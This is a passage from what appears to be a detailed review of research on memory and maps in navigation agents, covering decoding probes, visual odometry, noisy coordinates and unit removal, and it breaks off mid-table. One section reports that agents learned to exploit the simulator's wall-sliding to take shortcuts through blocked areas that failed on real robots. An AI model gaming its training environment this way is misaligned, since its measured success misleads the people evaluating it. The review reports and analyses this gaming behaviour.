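The score was intersection over union, the area that the drawn and true maps share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It averaged 32.5% for maps drawn from the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for maps drawn from an untrained network's memory. Where an agent had walked along one wall, some maps also showed a second, parallel wall that the agent had never touched, forming a corridor.

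The gap between 32.5 and 12.5 is large, and scores improve across the whole distribution. The maps themselves are still rough. If the drawn and true areas are equal, a score of 32.5% means that about half of each overlaps the other. The paper calls the maps "detailed", which seems generous for the average case, and its appendix includes one that is badly wrong.

The second wall may come from the decoder's training on other floor plans. Wijmans and colleagues likewise say that the memory is necessary for these predictions but not sufficient. Even the free space near the path may come from a record of the agent's past positions, which is simpler than a map. The agent can only have walked where there was room, so a decoder that recovers those positions can mark a strip around them as open.

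The memory contains the agent's past positions. Another set of decoders estimated where the agent had been a given number of steps earlier. At 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received memories from unrelated episodes.

These decoders did worse on excursions than on the rest of the path. The paper concludes that the agent "forgets" its detours and keeps mainly what is relevant to reaching the goal. It says this partly explains the shortcuts, because a probe agent cannot repeat a loop that is missing from its memory. This explanation claims less than the idea that the agent makes inferences about unexplored rooms, and it fits the measurements well.

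The evidence for forgetting has its own weakness, the error measure. The researchers divided each error by the distance between the agent's current and past positions. That distance is often small on a loop, which brings the agent back near where it was, so the same miss in metres counts for more. The decoders may also have learned that most paths are fairly direct, and so placed points on a loop too close to the main route. The memory could therefore still contain detours in a less accessible form, even though they are decoded less accurately.

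Decoders for future positions show a similar pattern. They beat chance at ten steps ahead, but further ahead their relative error was worse than chance, because their predictions were far off whenever the agent was about to backtrack. The researchers point out that an agent trained to reach its goal quickly would not enter a path if it already had the information that the path was a dead end. So the memory may well contain an expected route, but not the mistakes the agent is about to make.

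### Whether "map" is the right word

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that enables intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and by that definition their agents have one. The word usually means more than that. In an appendix, they compare their findings with the stricter idea of a cognitive map in the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*.

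On that account, as the appendix presents it, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is, but it must first locate itself on the map. The blind agents never do this, since they receive their exact position at every step. Even the probe agents without position readings began at one end of a route the first agent had just walked.

The stricter account also ties the map to particular cells in the brain. Place cells fire when an animal is at a certain spot, and grid cells fire at regularly spaced spots across the ground. The appendix lists both, although neuroscientists reported grid cells only in 2005, long after the book. The researchers do not claim that their network stores space this way. They concede that their results do not fully meet the 1978 definition, and note that others have used the term "cognitive map" more loosely since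 Edward Tolman's work on rats in 1948.

Banino and colleagues (2018) had already obtained a result closer to the biology. They trained an LSTM directly on path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements, and units resembling grid cells appeared in it. They then trained a navigation agent that used this network. The blind agents need path integration less because the software does it for them. Wijmans and colleagues leave to future work whether these agents contain grid-like units.

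The lack of brain-like cells seems a minor objection, since a machine could have a good map in some other form. A more serious gap is that every transplant used the same two places, S and T. Much of a map's value is that it helps with journeys other than the one on which it was made. To test this, a probe agent could start at S and head for a third point, in a side room that the first agent had passed or briefly entered. If the transplanted memory shortened that trip too, a stored route to T would no longer explain the result. The paper does not include this experiment, though it would be easy to set up because start-frame coordinates can specify any point in the building. If the agent really does discard its detours, the memory would probably help much less on such a trip.

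The evidence supports a learned spatial memory of the route and its immediate surroundings, in coordinates that another agent can use in both directions. It does not yet support a map that an agent could use to reach a new destination. The paper is inconsistent about this difference. Its appendix distinguishes the blind agents' memory from a cognitive map, but its conclusion suggests that cognitive maps may be a "natural solution" for all navigating agents.

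Wijmans put this more boldly to Georgia Tech: "Mammals build maps, insects build maps, and now AI agents build maps." The argument draws on convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. However, the paper's introduction notes that researchers disagree about whether insects such as ants and bees form maps. The evidence for AI agents is so far limited to blind ones, because the same floor-plan decoding gave inconclusive results when the agent had a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps develop only when training offers no easier way to succeed.

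An agent may not need a map even for a task that seems to require one. In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) trained small networks with no memory to find a hidden patch in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. Biologists often assume that animals need a cognitive map for this kind of task. The networks could detect only which wall was in each direction, not how far away it was, yet they reached the patch from random starting points. Some moved in straight segments and turned sharply when two corners of the arena appeared at particular angles, while others approached in loops.

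This does not undercut the blind agents' result. The arena and the patch never changed, so training could store the solution in the network's weights, much as it did for the blind agents with global coordinates. Training can't do this for an unfamiliar building. But the arena experiment weakens the claim that maps are the natural solution to navigation in general, and it shows why reaching a hidden goal is, on its own, poor evidence of a map.

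### Related experiments since 2023

No independent replication or detailed critique of the memory transplant appears to have been published by October 2026. In the closest related experiment, reported in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent agent in random mazes of 10 by 10 cells, where it could see only the 3 by 3 cells around it. Each time it reached the goal, they returned it to the start without resetting its memory. Its first trip through a maze was often roundabout, and later trips became shorter. Over 10,000 unseen mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final trips scored 0.92 on a measure of path optimality.

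This resembles the transplant, except that the same agent forms the memory and benefits from it, so the result does not depend on a second agent trained to read it.

Jin and Jia also intervened directly on the agent's memory. They looked for directions in it that varied with the shape of the agent's path, and found ten pairs with correlations above 0.8. Disturbing the dimensions most involved doubled the path length and halved the success rate. The blind-agent study contains no such intervention. However, the maze agent had very limited vision rather than none, and it trained on repeated trips through the same maze. It therefore had a direct incentive to remember the layout, which the blind agents lacked because they made no second trip.

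Two further studies tested agents that can see. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied how often agents had access to a landmark and a shortcut during training. Agents that had learned to navigate by the landmark encoded it more robustly in their networks, however often they encountered it. As with the finding on detours, what a network represents depends on how the agent uses it. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) examined what a fast-moving physical robot holds in memory over 262 navigation episodes. A real robot must also cope with imperfect motion. Wijmans and colleagues list the lack of it among the limits of their study, since their blind agents moved exactly as commanded unless a wall stopped them and always received correct position readings.

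## What happens when a point goal's coordinates are stale, noisy or wrong

The blind agents always received their exact position, as did most sighted point-goal agents from the same years. Several groups have since kept the task the same but removed or corrupted the position readings, showing how much of the agents' success depended on them.

### The ceiling with perfect coordinates

The DD-PPO agent of Wijmans and colleagues set the standard in 2019. It trained for 2.5 billion steps, which took just under three days on 64 graphics processors. In unfamiliar Gibson buildings, it failed about one episode in 1,000 and performed within 3% of a planner that had the floor plan. An agent that regularly took wrong turns or explored dead ends could not come that close. The researchers hypothesized that it had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out.

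The DD-PPO paper described PointGoal navigation as essentially solved for agents with GPS+Compass, but still an open problem without it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) cites DD-PPO's result without the sensor: an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and 15% after 2.5 billion, even with noise-free images and movements.

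GPS+Compass keeps the goal's direction up to date and makes it easy for the agent to tell when it has arrived. Losing the sensor hurts performance mostly because the agent can no longer easily recognize that it has reached the goal.

### Removing the position sensor

In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), Datta, Maksymets and colleagues gave each agent the goal once, relative to its starting position and heading, and removed GPS+Compass. At first, movement was exact, so a forward command moved the agent 0.25 m unless something was in the way. Over 994 episodes in 14 unfamiliar Gibson buildings, an agent given its true position succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 9.9% for an agent without it.

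Datta and colleagues also tested dead reckoning, in which the agent tracks its movement by counting each forward command as 0.25 m and each turn as 10°. Even with exact movements, it succeeded in 31.1% of episodes, because collisions make this count inaccurate and the agent has no way to detect the error.

Visual odometry, which estimates the agent's movement from its camera images, raised success to 53.5%. The odometry network compares two consecutive depth images to estimate how far the agent moved and turned, and software then uses that estimate to update the goal's coordinates.

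They also tried to teach the navigation network to track its position internally. During training, one agent had to predict the goal's current egocentric coordinates from its hidden state, and reached 19.2% success. Another had to predict its own last movement and reached 9.0%, no better than the agent with no help. These networks trained for at most 60 million steps, so the experiment may understate what a recurrent network can learn. The blind probe agents described earlier, for example, often completed short trips after the researchers zeroed their position readings.

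A success rate of 9.9% suggests an agent that is lost, but the agent without a position sensor usually came quite close to the goal. Datta and colleagues introduced a measure called SoftSPL to show this. It replaces the all-or-nothing success term in SPL with the share of the initial distance that the agent covered:

SoftSPL = (1 − d_T/d₀) · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

Here d₀ is the walkable distance to the goal at the start, d_T is the distance at the end, and ℓ and p are the shortest and actual path lengths, as before. An agent that starts 8 m away, walks straight towards the goal and stops 1 m short has an SPL of 0 but a SoftSPL of 0.875. The agent without a position sensor had an average SoftSPL of 0.726, compared with 0.865 for the agent given its true position.

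### Noise alone does little harm

Real robots have noisy cameras and wheels that slip. The 2020 Habitat challenge added both and removed GPS+Compass. It also switched off sliding, increased the turn angle to 30° and widened the stopping radius to 0.36 m. According to Zhao and colleagues, agents that had succeeded 99.6% of the time under ideal conditions succeeded 0.3% of the time under these. The winning entry in 2020 succeeded 29.0% of the time.

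To find out which change was responsible, researchers kept the noise but gave the agent its true position again. Zhao and colleagues' agent then succeeded in 97% of episodes. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, raised this to 99.8%, with an SPL of 80%. Even a planner that used the true floor plan reached an SPL of only 84%, because noisy movements can push any agent off the shortest path. So an agent can learn to cope with this amount of noise almost perfectly as long as its coordinates are right.

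Noise does much more harm when the agent has to estimate its own position. Datta and colleagues added motion errors measured on LoCoBot, a small robot, to their test. After retraining, the agent given its true position still succeeded in 92.4% of episodes. The success rate of the agent using visual odometry fell from 53.5% to 6.0%, even after they had retrained both its odometry and its navigation network.

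Noisy movements barely reduced the success rate of one baseline tested by Datta and colleagues, a classic robotics pipeline that located itself with ORB-SLAM2, a program for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), and planned its route on a map. It succeeded 70.8% of the time with exact movements and 70.0% with noisy ones, although its routes were very inefficient. Datta and colleagues attribute its high success and low SPL (success weighted by path length) to hand-written planning rules, which include a random action about one step in ten to free a stuck robot. Random actions may explain the inefficient routes, but they don't help the robot work out where to stop. The success rate more likely held steady because SLAM can correct accumulated errors by matching the current view to places it has already mapped.

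### Visual odometry and drift

Zhao and colleagues and Partsey and colleagues kept the approach of Datta and colleagues and improved the odometry. At each step, a network looks at the last two camera frames and estimates the agent's displacement Δp, expressed in its previous egocentric frame, and its turn Δθ. The software then updates the goal:

gₜ₊₁ = R(−Δθ)(gₜ − Δp)

The agent applies the conversion from the second section one step at a time. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so an error at step 10 is still there at step 100, and later errors add to it. This accumulation is called drift.

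In the best version of Zhao and colleagues' system before fine-tuning, the average error per step was about 1 cm in each direction and 0.4° in heading. If the heading errors are independent and equally likely to be left or right, they partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 4° after 100 steps. A goal 5 m away then appears 0.34 m from its true position, which is almost the whole stopping radius. If the errors always go the same way, the heading is off by about 39° after 100 steps.

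The direction of the error determines how the agent fails. If the agent counts movement that did not happen, as dead reckoning does when a wall blocks a forward step, it tends to stop before the goal. If it underestimates each step by 4%, it walks about 0.4 m too far over 10 m. A heading error leaves it to one side of the goal.

Zhao and colleagues improved the odometry through several small changes. Using colour and depth images together gave 61% success on the validation episodes, against 52% for colour alone and 54% for depth alone. Randomly disabling units during training, to make the estimates less sensitive to noise, raised this to 68%, and training a separate network for each type of action raised it to 75%. They also required the estimates for a pair of frames and for the same pair in reverse order to cancel out. With further changes, success reached 82% on the validation buildings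 and 71.7% on the 2020 challenge's test set.

Partsey and colleagues mainly used more data, increasing the training set from 500,000 to 5 million pairs of frames. They also enlarged the odometry network, gave it the agent's action as an input and added mirror-image copies of the frames. Success on the validation episodes rose from 64% to 96%, and the system reached 94% in the 2021 challenge. They kept the navigation network's weights fixed throughout, so the whole improvement came from better coordinates.

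Their odometry worked less well in other buildings. When they moved the system from Gibson to Matterport3D, success fell from 96.0% to 79.4%, whereas with true positions it fell from 99.8% to 94.4%. (Their text gives the first drop as 19 points, but the figures in their table differ by 17.) They conclude that the odometry was too specialised to the Gibson scans. Matterport3D's larger buildings probably also mean longer routes, which would let more error accumulate, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

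The odometry in both studies also learned from true displacements supplied by the simulator, which a robot in someone's home cannot get. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Unsupervised Visual Odometry and Action Integration for PointGoal Navigation in Indoor Environment* by training the odometry on how well its estimated movement explains the change from one frame to the next. They then used its position estimates to train another module that helps the agent keep track of where it is.

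Partsey and colleagues found growing evidence that an agent can navigate without an explicit map, meaning one that its designers built in. They leave open whether a map might still help indirectly by keeping the position estimate accurate over long distances. The SLAM baseline's steady success rate suggests that it might.

### Near misses and lost agents

In the table, the rows without noise come from Datta and colleagues, and the rows with noise come from Partsey and colleagues. Both groups used Gibson buildings but different stopping radii, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

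| Conditions | Source of position | Success | SoftSPL | Average final distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 0.2 m radius | True position | 94.8% | 0.865 | 0.39 m |
| No noise, 0.2 m radius | Visual odometry | 53.5% | 0.813 | 0.96 m |
| No noise, 0.2 m radius | Dead reckoning | 31.1% | 0.797 | 1.05 m |
| No noise, 0.2 m radius | None | 9.9% | 0.726 | 1.57 m |
| Noise, 0.36 m radius | True position | 99.8% | 0.770 | 0.16 m |
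| Noise, 0.36 m radius | Best visual odometry | 96.0% | 0.764 | 0.20 m |
| Noise, 0.36 m radius | Basic visual odometry | 64.0% | 0.726 | 0.58 m |

In Partsey and colleagues' experiments, replacing basic odometry with true positions raises the success rate by 36 points but SoftSPL by only 0.044. So poor coordinates of this kind mostly make the agent stop in the wrong place and have little effect on its route.

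The final distances support this. With true positions and no noise, 94.8% of episodes ended within 0.2 m of the goal. The average over all episodes was 0.39 m, so the failures must have ended at least 3.8 m away on average. With no position source, the failures ended at most 1.75 m away on average. An agent with good coordinates seldom fails but is usually far from the goal when it does, while an agent with bad coordinates often stops in roughly the right part of the room.

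The contrast is even sharper in Matterport3D. By the same arithmetic, when Partsey and colleagues' agent had its true position but still failed, it ended an average of at least 16 m from the goal. Better odometry would not prevent these failures, because the agent already had perfect coordinates.

Datta and colleagues describe the near misses as premature stops, but their averages don't show whether the agents stopped short of the goal, beyond it or beside it.

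Stopping was also the hardest part on a physical robot. Partsey and colleagues put their agent on a LoCoBot without further training and ran nine episodes. It avoided obstacles well and covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average, but it succeeded only once.

### A robot with two position estimates

Janny and colleagues studied a faster robot in much more detail. They ran all 262 episodes in one building, on a standard set of 20 routes or a subset of 14. Three times a second, the agent chose one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. It succeeded if it stopped within 1 m of the goal.

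The goal's coordinates were fixed in the start frame. The robot supplied two estimates of its position in that frame, one from adding up wheel rotations and the other from AMCL, a standard program that matches lidar (laser range) readings against a stored map of the building. The navigation network received only the resulting position, not the map.

The network therefore had to convert the goal to egocentric coordinates itself. To help it, Janny and colleagues added a linear layer during training that predicted the current egocentric goal from the hidden state, supervised by the true value from the simulator. A linear decoder that recovers the egocentric goal from this agent's memory would be recovering information that the training deliberately put there.

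In four runs of the 20 routes, the agent succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. In all these runs, the researchers cleared its memory once it came within 2 m of the goal. They tested this choice by varying when the memory was cleared:

| When the memory was cleared | Reported success | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 8 of 20 |
| Within 2 m of the goal | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| Every 30 s | 85% | 17 of 20 |
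| Every 10 s | 80% | 16 of 20 |
| Every 3 s | 75% | 15 of 20 |

Janny and colleagues label all five results as coming from the 14-route subset, but four of them cannot have. No whole number of episodes out of 14 gives 40%, 75%, 80% or 85%, though all four figures fit 20 episodes. The fifth result, 100%, has the same SPL and timing score as the default result in their other 14-episode tests, so it was almost certainly carried over from those.

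The 14 routes on which the agent always succeeded also appear to be easier than the full set of 20, which includes one on which it always failed. The 92.5% average on all 20 routes is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, clearing the memory every 3 s lowers the success rate by about 17 points, not 25. Janny and colleagues describe a steady decline as the resets become more frequent, but the 30 s, 10 s and 3 s results differ by only one episode each.

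An agent that kept its whole memory succeeded about half as often as one whose memory was cleared every three seconds, a difference too large to dismiss. The researchers link this to the static goal and say that clearing the memory near the goal keeps the agent from stopping too early.

Each periodic reset cleared the memory, but it also moved the start frame to the robot's current position and heading and recalculated the goal in that frame. The reset near the goal presumably did the same. Right after a reset, the static goal and the egocentric goal are identical again, so the improvement may come from fresh coordinates, from removing errors stored in the memory, or from both.

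These explanations would be hard to separate. Janny and colleagues argue that clearing the memory but keeping the old frame would erase whatever the agent had stored to smooth out noise in its position readings. If they changed the frame but kept the memory, the memory would no longer match the coordinates. Either test could make the agent fail for reasons that have little to do with the original problem.

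In another test, the researchers replaced the lidar-based position estimate with one from camera images. Their program looked up the robot's current view in a database of 12,000 pictures of the building and calculated the position from matching details. The robot had succeeded in all 14 episodes with lidar but succeeded in only 6 (42.9%) with camera images, which the researchers attribute to imprecise stops. They don't report how large the position errors were, so the result doesn't show how much error the agent could tolerate.

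They also compared bad position readings with changes to the robot's own motion, such as a slower response to commands. To compare them on the same scale, they measured how far each disturbance displaced the robot over a set of five-second action sequences. For the same displacement, noise in the odometry lowered success the most. In a separate analysis, they corrupted one input at a time and also found that the agent depended heavily on odometry and range readings, and much less on camera images and the second position estimate.

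That last result seems to conflict with the damage done by the camera-based position estimate. A likely reason is that an agent doesn't need the second estimate while its wheel odometry is accurate, but does need it when the wheels slip on a real floor.

Correct coordinates were not enough for this robot, however. An otherwise similar agent that had trained with instant changes of speed succeeded in 98.3% of simulated episodes under those conditions. Its success rate fell to 27.6% when the simulated robot accelerated and braked realistically, although the agent still received position readings, and to 10% on the real robot. The finding that position is the only bottleneck therefore holds for the slow, stepwise movement used by Partsey and colleagues, but not for a robot that has to anticipate its own momentum.

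### Goals that need a long detour

In the tests by Janny and colleagues, one route always failed. Its goal was close in a straight line but a long way to travel, and they attribute the failures to poor long-term planning. In another episode, the robot turned into a closed-off area, although a person could have seen from the starting point that there was no way through. They call this mistake "tunnel vision". It mostly just delayed the robot, which usually noticed that it was blocked and eventually found another way.

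Point goals are prone to this failure because their coordinates always give a direction, even when a wall blocks the way. This is why the hand-written goal follower described earlier usually failed. Trained agents are much better at getting round obstacles because their reward depends on the walkable distance to the goal. But in an unfamiliar building they have to guess the way round, and experience of ordinary floor plans helps least when the layout is unusual.

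### Sliding along walls

Agents with perfect coordinates also learned to exploit the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation models in simulation and on a real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so scores in simulation barely predicted which model would do better on the robot.

They traced part of the problem to sliding, the simulator setting described in the first section. Agents had learned to use sliding for short cuts that appeared to pass through walls and other blocked areas, and this behaviour failed badly on the real robot. After the researchers switched sliding off, simulated scores predicted real performance better.

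Later work adopted this setting. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also counted an episode as a failure after more than 40 collisions.

Sliding along walls makes a point goal easier to reach because an agent can keep pushing towards it after a collision. This works only if the position readings include the slide. Suppose an agent walks into a wall at 30° to its surface and slides without friction. A 0.25 m step then moves it 0.22 m along the wall, but dead reckoning places it 0.125 m inside the wall. After two such steps the error is 0.25 m, which can make the agent miss a 0.2 m stopping radius. GPS+Compass avoids this error because it gives the agent its correct position.

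### Reliance on coordinates and the format of the memory

Replacing the coordinates is a direct intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a decoder does that the agent relies on them. Partsey and colleagues changed only the position estimates, and success rose from 64% to 99.8%, so the coordinates must have caused the difference. The cameras did not make up for bad coordinates, at least in stopping, which is unsurprising because a point goal is often a bare patch of floor that looks like any other.

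These results are much weaker evidence about how the network stores the goal. In the systems of Zhao and colleagues and Partsey and colleagues, software outside the navigation network converts the goal to egocentric coordinates. The network may copy these coordinates into its memory or just use each new value as it arrives, and bad values would cause the same missed stops either way.

Janny and colleagues' agent had to do the conversion internally, but its sensitivity to odometry does not show which of the two methods described earlier it used. It could have calculated the goal's direction from a stored position and heading, or updated an egocentric goal after every movement. Janny and colleagues suggest a process like a Kalman filter, which predicts the robot's next position from a model of its motion and then corrects the prediction with sensor readings. The agent's sensitivity to both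 motion and odometry fits this idea, but it is also compatible with an agent that takes its position straight from the sensors and uses what it has learned about its own motion only to steer.

A brief false reading could help distinguish these possibilities. If the position input jumped by 1 m for a single step and then returned to normal, an agent that recalculated the goal from the latest reading would recover at once. An agent that summed the changes between readings would also recover if it counted both the jump and the return, but it would keep the error if it discounted one of them as implausible. An agent that worked like a Kalman filter would shift its estimate only partly towards the false reading and then correct it over the next few steps.

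## Probes and unit removal in point-goal and object-goal agents

Corrupting a point goal's coordinates shows that the agent depends on them, but not what it keeps in memory. The same test is impossible for an object-goal agent, which is given only a word such as "chair" and has no coordinates to corrupt. Dwivedi and colleagues examined the memory of both kinds of agent with one set of tests, iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts). They decode facts about the room from the agent's memory, rank the memory units by how much each helps the decoder, and then switch off the highest-ranked units to see whether the agent still reaches its goal.

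### Eight networks on the same routes

The agents worked in single rooms of the AI2-THOR simulator. Each agent's memory was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 512 units whose values a linear layer turned into action scores. For each task, the researchers trained one agent with a frozen ResNet pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, and another with a small vision network trained along with the rest of the agent.

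The point-goal agents received the target's current distance and direction at every step, so their goal was dynamic. The object-goal agents received a category label and the camera image. Unlike most ObjectNav agents, they had no GPS+Compass, which affects several of the comparisons below.

The ResNet agents succeeded in 92.5% of point-goal episodes and 45.8% of object-goal episodes. Those with the small vision network succeeded in 87.8% and 12.4%, respectively. Each of the four trained agents had an untrained counterpart with random recurrent weights. The untrained ResNet versions kept their pretrained vision network.

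To collect data for the decoders, the researchers made all eight networks follow routes recorded by a person who had explored each room thoroughly, with deliberate collisions and repeat visits. A good agent choosing its own route rarely bumps into anything or returns to a place it has already searched, so its memory would contain few examples of either. The researchers trained the decoders on 59 routes and tested them on 42 in other rooms, with routes averaging nearly 500 steps.

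### How the units are ranked

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each property. Each decoder is a series of gradient-boosted decision trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a linear decoder, it can recover information that depends on combinations of units.

They then ranked the units by Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Here the members are the units and the result is the decoder's prediction. Suppose a decoder uses only two units, A and B. Given neither unit's value, it predicts a 30% chance that the target is visible. The prediction is 60% given only A, 50% given only B, and 90% given both. If A is added first, it contributes 30 points and B then contributes another 30. If B is added first, it contributes 20 and A then contributes 40. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over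 the two orders, so A gets 35 points and B gets 25, which add up to the full rise of 60.

The 512 units can be ordered in far too many ways to try each one, but decision trees allow an exact shortcut, which is one reason the researchers chose them. They ranked each unit by the average size of its Shapley value over all the test samples.

This ranking measures how much the decoder relies on each unit, not how much the agent does. If two units carry the same information, the trees may use only one, and the other will rank low even if the agent relies on it.

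### What the decoders recovered

| Property | Object-goal agent (ResNet) | Point-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction of the target | Better than untrained | Yes, but also from untrained networks |
| Target visible and within 1 m | Better than untrained | Not tested |
| Free space around the agent | Better than untrained, mainly ahead | Yes, but also from untrained networks |
| Places already visited | Better than untrained | No |
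| Distance from the start | Barely better than untrained | Yes, in trained agents only |
| Collisions | Barely better than untrained | No |

The decoder predicted free space moderately well for the object-goal agent. For the spot two grid steps straight ahead, its predictions correlated at 0.45 with the truth. Given one open and one blocked spot, it would rate the open one as more likely to be open 75% of the time. Accuracy fell towards the space behind the agent, which its camera could not see, so much of this information may come from the current image rather than the agent's memory.

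Visit history requires memory, but a decoder can partly predict it from how long the episode has lasted, since most places are familiar late in a long route. Elapsed time could be decoded from another object-goal agent, but Ye and colleagues found little sign in that agent of the distance to the goal or the time spent in one place.

The distance from the start is probably missing because the agent has no GPS+Compass sensor. It would have to estimate its movement from images and add up those estimates over hundreds of steps. So this result does not show that searching for an object keeps an agent from tracking where it began.

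The contrast with blind agents is clearer for collisions. Wijmans and colleagues could reliably decode the last collision from a blind agent's memory, but probing for collisions worked poorly in agents with cameras. These agents usually see an obstacle before they hit it and have less need to detect the impact. The routes contained many deliberate collisions, so a lack of examples cannot explain the poor result.

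### Tracing free space to the goal sensor

Decoders recovered free space all around the point-goal agents, including behind them, even when the agents' networks were untrained. To find the source of this information, Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time.

Replacing the goal sensor's readings with random noise while leaving the images intact produced a pattern like the object-goal agent's, with free space easier to decode ahead of the agent than behind it. Keeping the goal readings but replacing every image with zeros reversed the pattern.

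A network without images can contain this information because a dynamic goal reveals the agent's movement. If the distance to the target drops from 3 m to 2.75 m, the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be open. After a forward step, that place is directly behind it. Even the untrained networks retain enough of the last reading for the trees to detect the step.

In the tests with images alone, training did not improve the ResNet point-goal agent's score for free space. It did improve the score of the agent with the small vision network, particularly for the space straight ahead. The researchers conclude that pretrained image features already supply as much information about free space as PointNav requires. Training on ObjectNav raised the ResNet agent's score well above that of its untrained counterpart, which had the same pretrained vision network, so ObjectNav may require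 more information about free space.

### Removing units from the object-goal agent

For the removal tests, the agents chose their own actions again. The researchers removed a unit by holding it at its average value.

In the ResNet object-goal agent, removing the 10 units that ranked highest for target visibility cut SPL much more than removing 50 random units, which had no significant effect. Removing more of the visibility units also lowered the success rate. The researchers infer that the agent first becomes worse at recognising its target, which makes episodes longer, and then begins to fail altogether.

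The label "visibility" may be misleading, however. The decoder's target was whether the object was in view and within 1 m, which is also the condition for a successful stop. The activation of Unit 10, which the researchers show in detail, was low when the agent roughly faced a bowl 3 m away and high when the bowl was about 1 m away. Such a unit could equally be a signal to stop. An agent that lost this signal would recognise the bowl, walk past it and keep going, which would also lower SPL first and success later. The researchers also had a measure of how much of the image the target covers, which could help separate the two explanations, but they did not test removing units ranked by it.

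Removing the free-space units also reduced SPL, though less drastically, and raised the success rate. The researchers suggest that the agent explored more. Their most prominent free-space unit, number 402, had high activation when an obstacle lay ahead, so an agent without it might be slower to turn away and enter parts of the room it would otherwise avoid.

### Removing units from the point-goal agent

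The unit-removal tests for point-goal navigation used the agent with the small vision network, which succeeded in 87.8% of episodes, rather than the slightly better ResNet agent. Removing up to 50 random units or 50 free-space units had almost no effect. Removing the 50 units that ranked highest for distance from the start reduced success and SPL almost to zero.

Six of those 50 units also ranked among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing just these six caused a drastic drop. The result for all 50 therefore may not mean that the agent steers by how far it has come, which it could work out from its goal readings.

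The highest-ranked unit for distance from the start was also nearly constant. Its variance was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, so it typically differed from its average by about 0.00007. Decision trees can still use such a unit, because they split values at a threshold that can be placed anywhere. The agent's output layer is linear, so a change of 0.00007 has almost no effect on the action scores unless the weight is enormous. Holding the unit at its average changes it by the same amount, so this unit cannot have caused the collapse. Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the decoder combined constant units with units for distance to the target.

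Removing the other 44 units and leaving the six in place would settle the matter. If the agent still reached its goals, it would not be using distance from the start, even though the trees can extract it. The paper reports no such test. It shows that the agent needs its stored distance to the target, but only the decoder supports the abstract's reference to "progress from the initial spawn location".

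With all 50 units removed, episodes ran to the 500-step limit, so the agent hardly ever used its stop action. This differs from the near misses in the previous section, where agents with bad coordinates stopped in the wrong place. The method of removal may explain the difference. If a unit that normally rises as the target gets closer is held at its average value, the agent may always compute that the target is still some distance away, and so not stop.

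### Five units or fifty

Dwivedi and colleagues report that about 5 of the 512 units represent the target in PointNav and about 50 in ObjectNav, and they call both codes sparse. The numbers may reflect a more compact code for coordinates than for objects. Such a difference would make sense, because a point goal arrives as two numbers, a distance and an angle, which a few units can hold, while an ObjectNav agent has to detect a mug or a television in an image and represent it in a form that works for many categories.

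But the two counts measure different things. The 50 seems to be the largest set that the researchers removed, since removing 10 units was already enough to cause the large fall in SPL. The 5 presumably refers to the six shared units, which are only those target-distance units that also ranked high for distance from the start. Two sets of 50 units drawn at random from 512 would share about five (50 × 50 / 512 = 4.9), so an overlap of six is close to what chance would produce. A fairer comparison would be six units against ten, though for two different properties and in agents with different vision networks.

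Another experiment in the paper points the other way. The researchers removed units that had not ranked as relevant to any property the agent had learned:

| Share of these units removed | Object-goal success | Object-goal SPL | Point-goal success | Point-goal SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.227 | 87.9% | 0.714 |
| 25% | 44.5% | 0.225 | 86.5% | 0.659 |
| 50% | 41.9% | 0.204 | 57.8% | 0.314 |

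The point-goal agent, whose target code is supposedly tiny, lost about a third of its successes when half of these units were removed. The object-goal agent lost less than a tenth. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the units encode properties the study did not test for. Fixing so many units at once may also have disrupted the network. In either case, the experiment does not support the idea that a point-goal agent relies on only a few units.

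The experiment shows that a few units can be critical even when 50 random ones are dispensable. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond these agents. The object-goal agent failed more often than it succeeded, and a better one might store quite different information. In a single room the target is never far away, so neither agent had much use for a long-term memory of the layout. The human routes made the comparison fair, but they led the networks through situations they would seldom reach on their own, and the rankings come from those situations.

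### Later probes of object-goal agents

Object-goal agents have improved considerably since then. *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (Eftekhar, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) started from an agent that succeeded in 70.0% of episodes in AI2-THOR rooms it had not trained in. Its vision network is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. At each step, the agent combines the image, goal category and last action into 1,568 numbers and passes them to a 512-unit recurrent memory. Just before the memory, the researchers inserted a bottleneck that compresses the 1,568 numbers into a weighted average of 256 learned codes, each 10 numbers long.

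Success rose to 78.4%. To see what the bottleneck had kept, they trained linear decoders on 10,000 frames from houses by professional designers:

| Property | Accuracy without bottleneck | Accuracy with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 125 object categories are in view | 0.10 | 0.05 |
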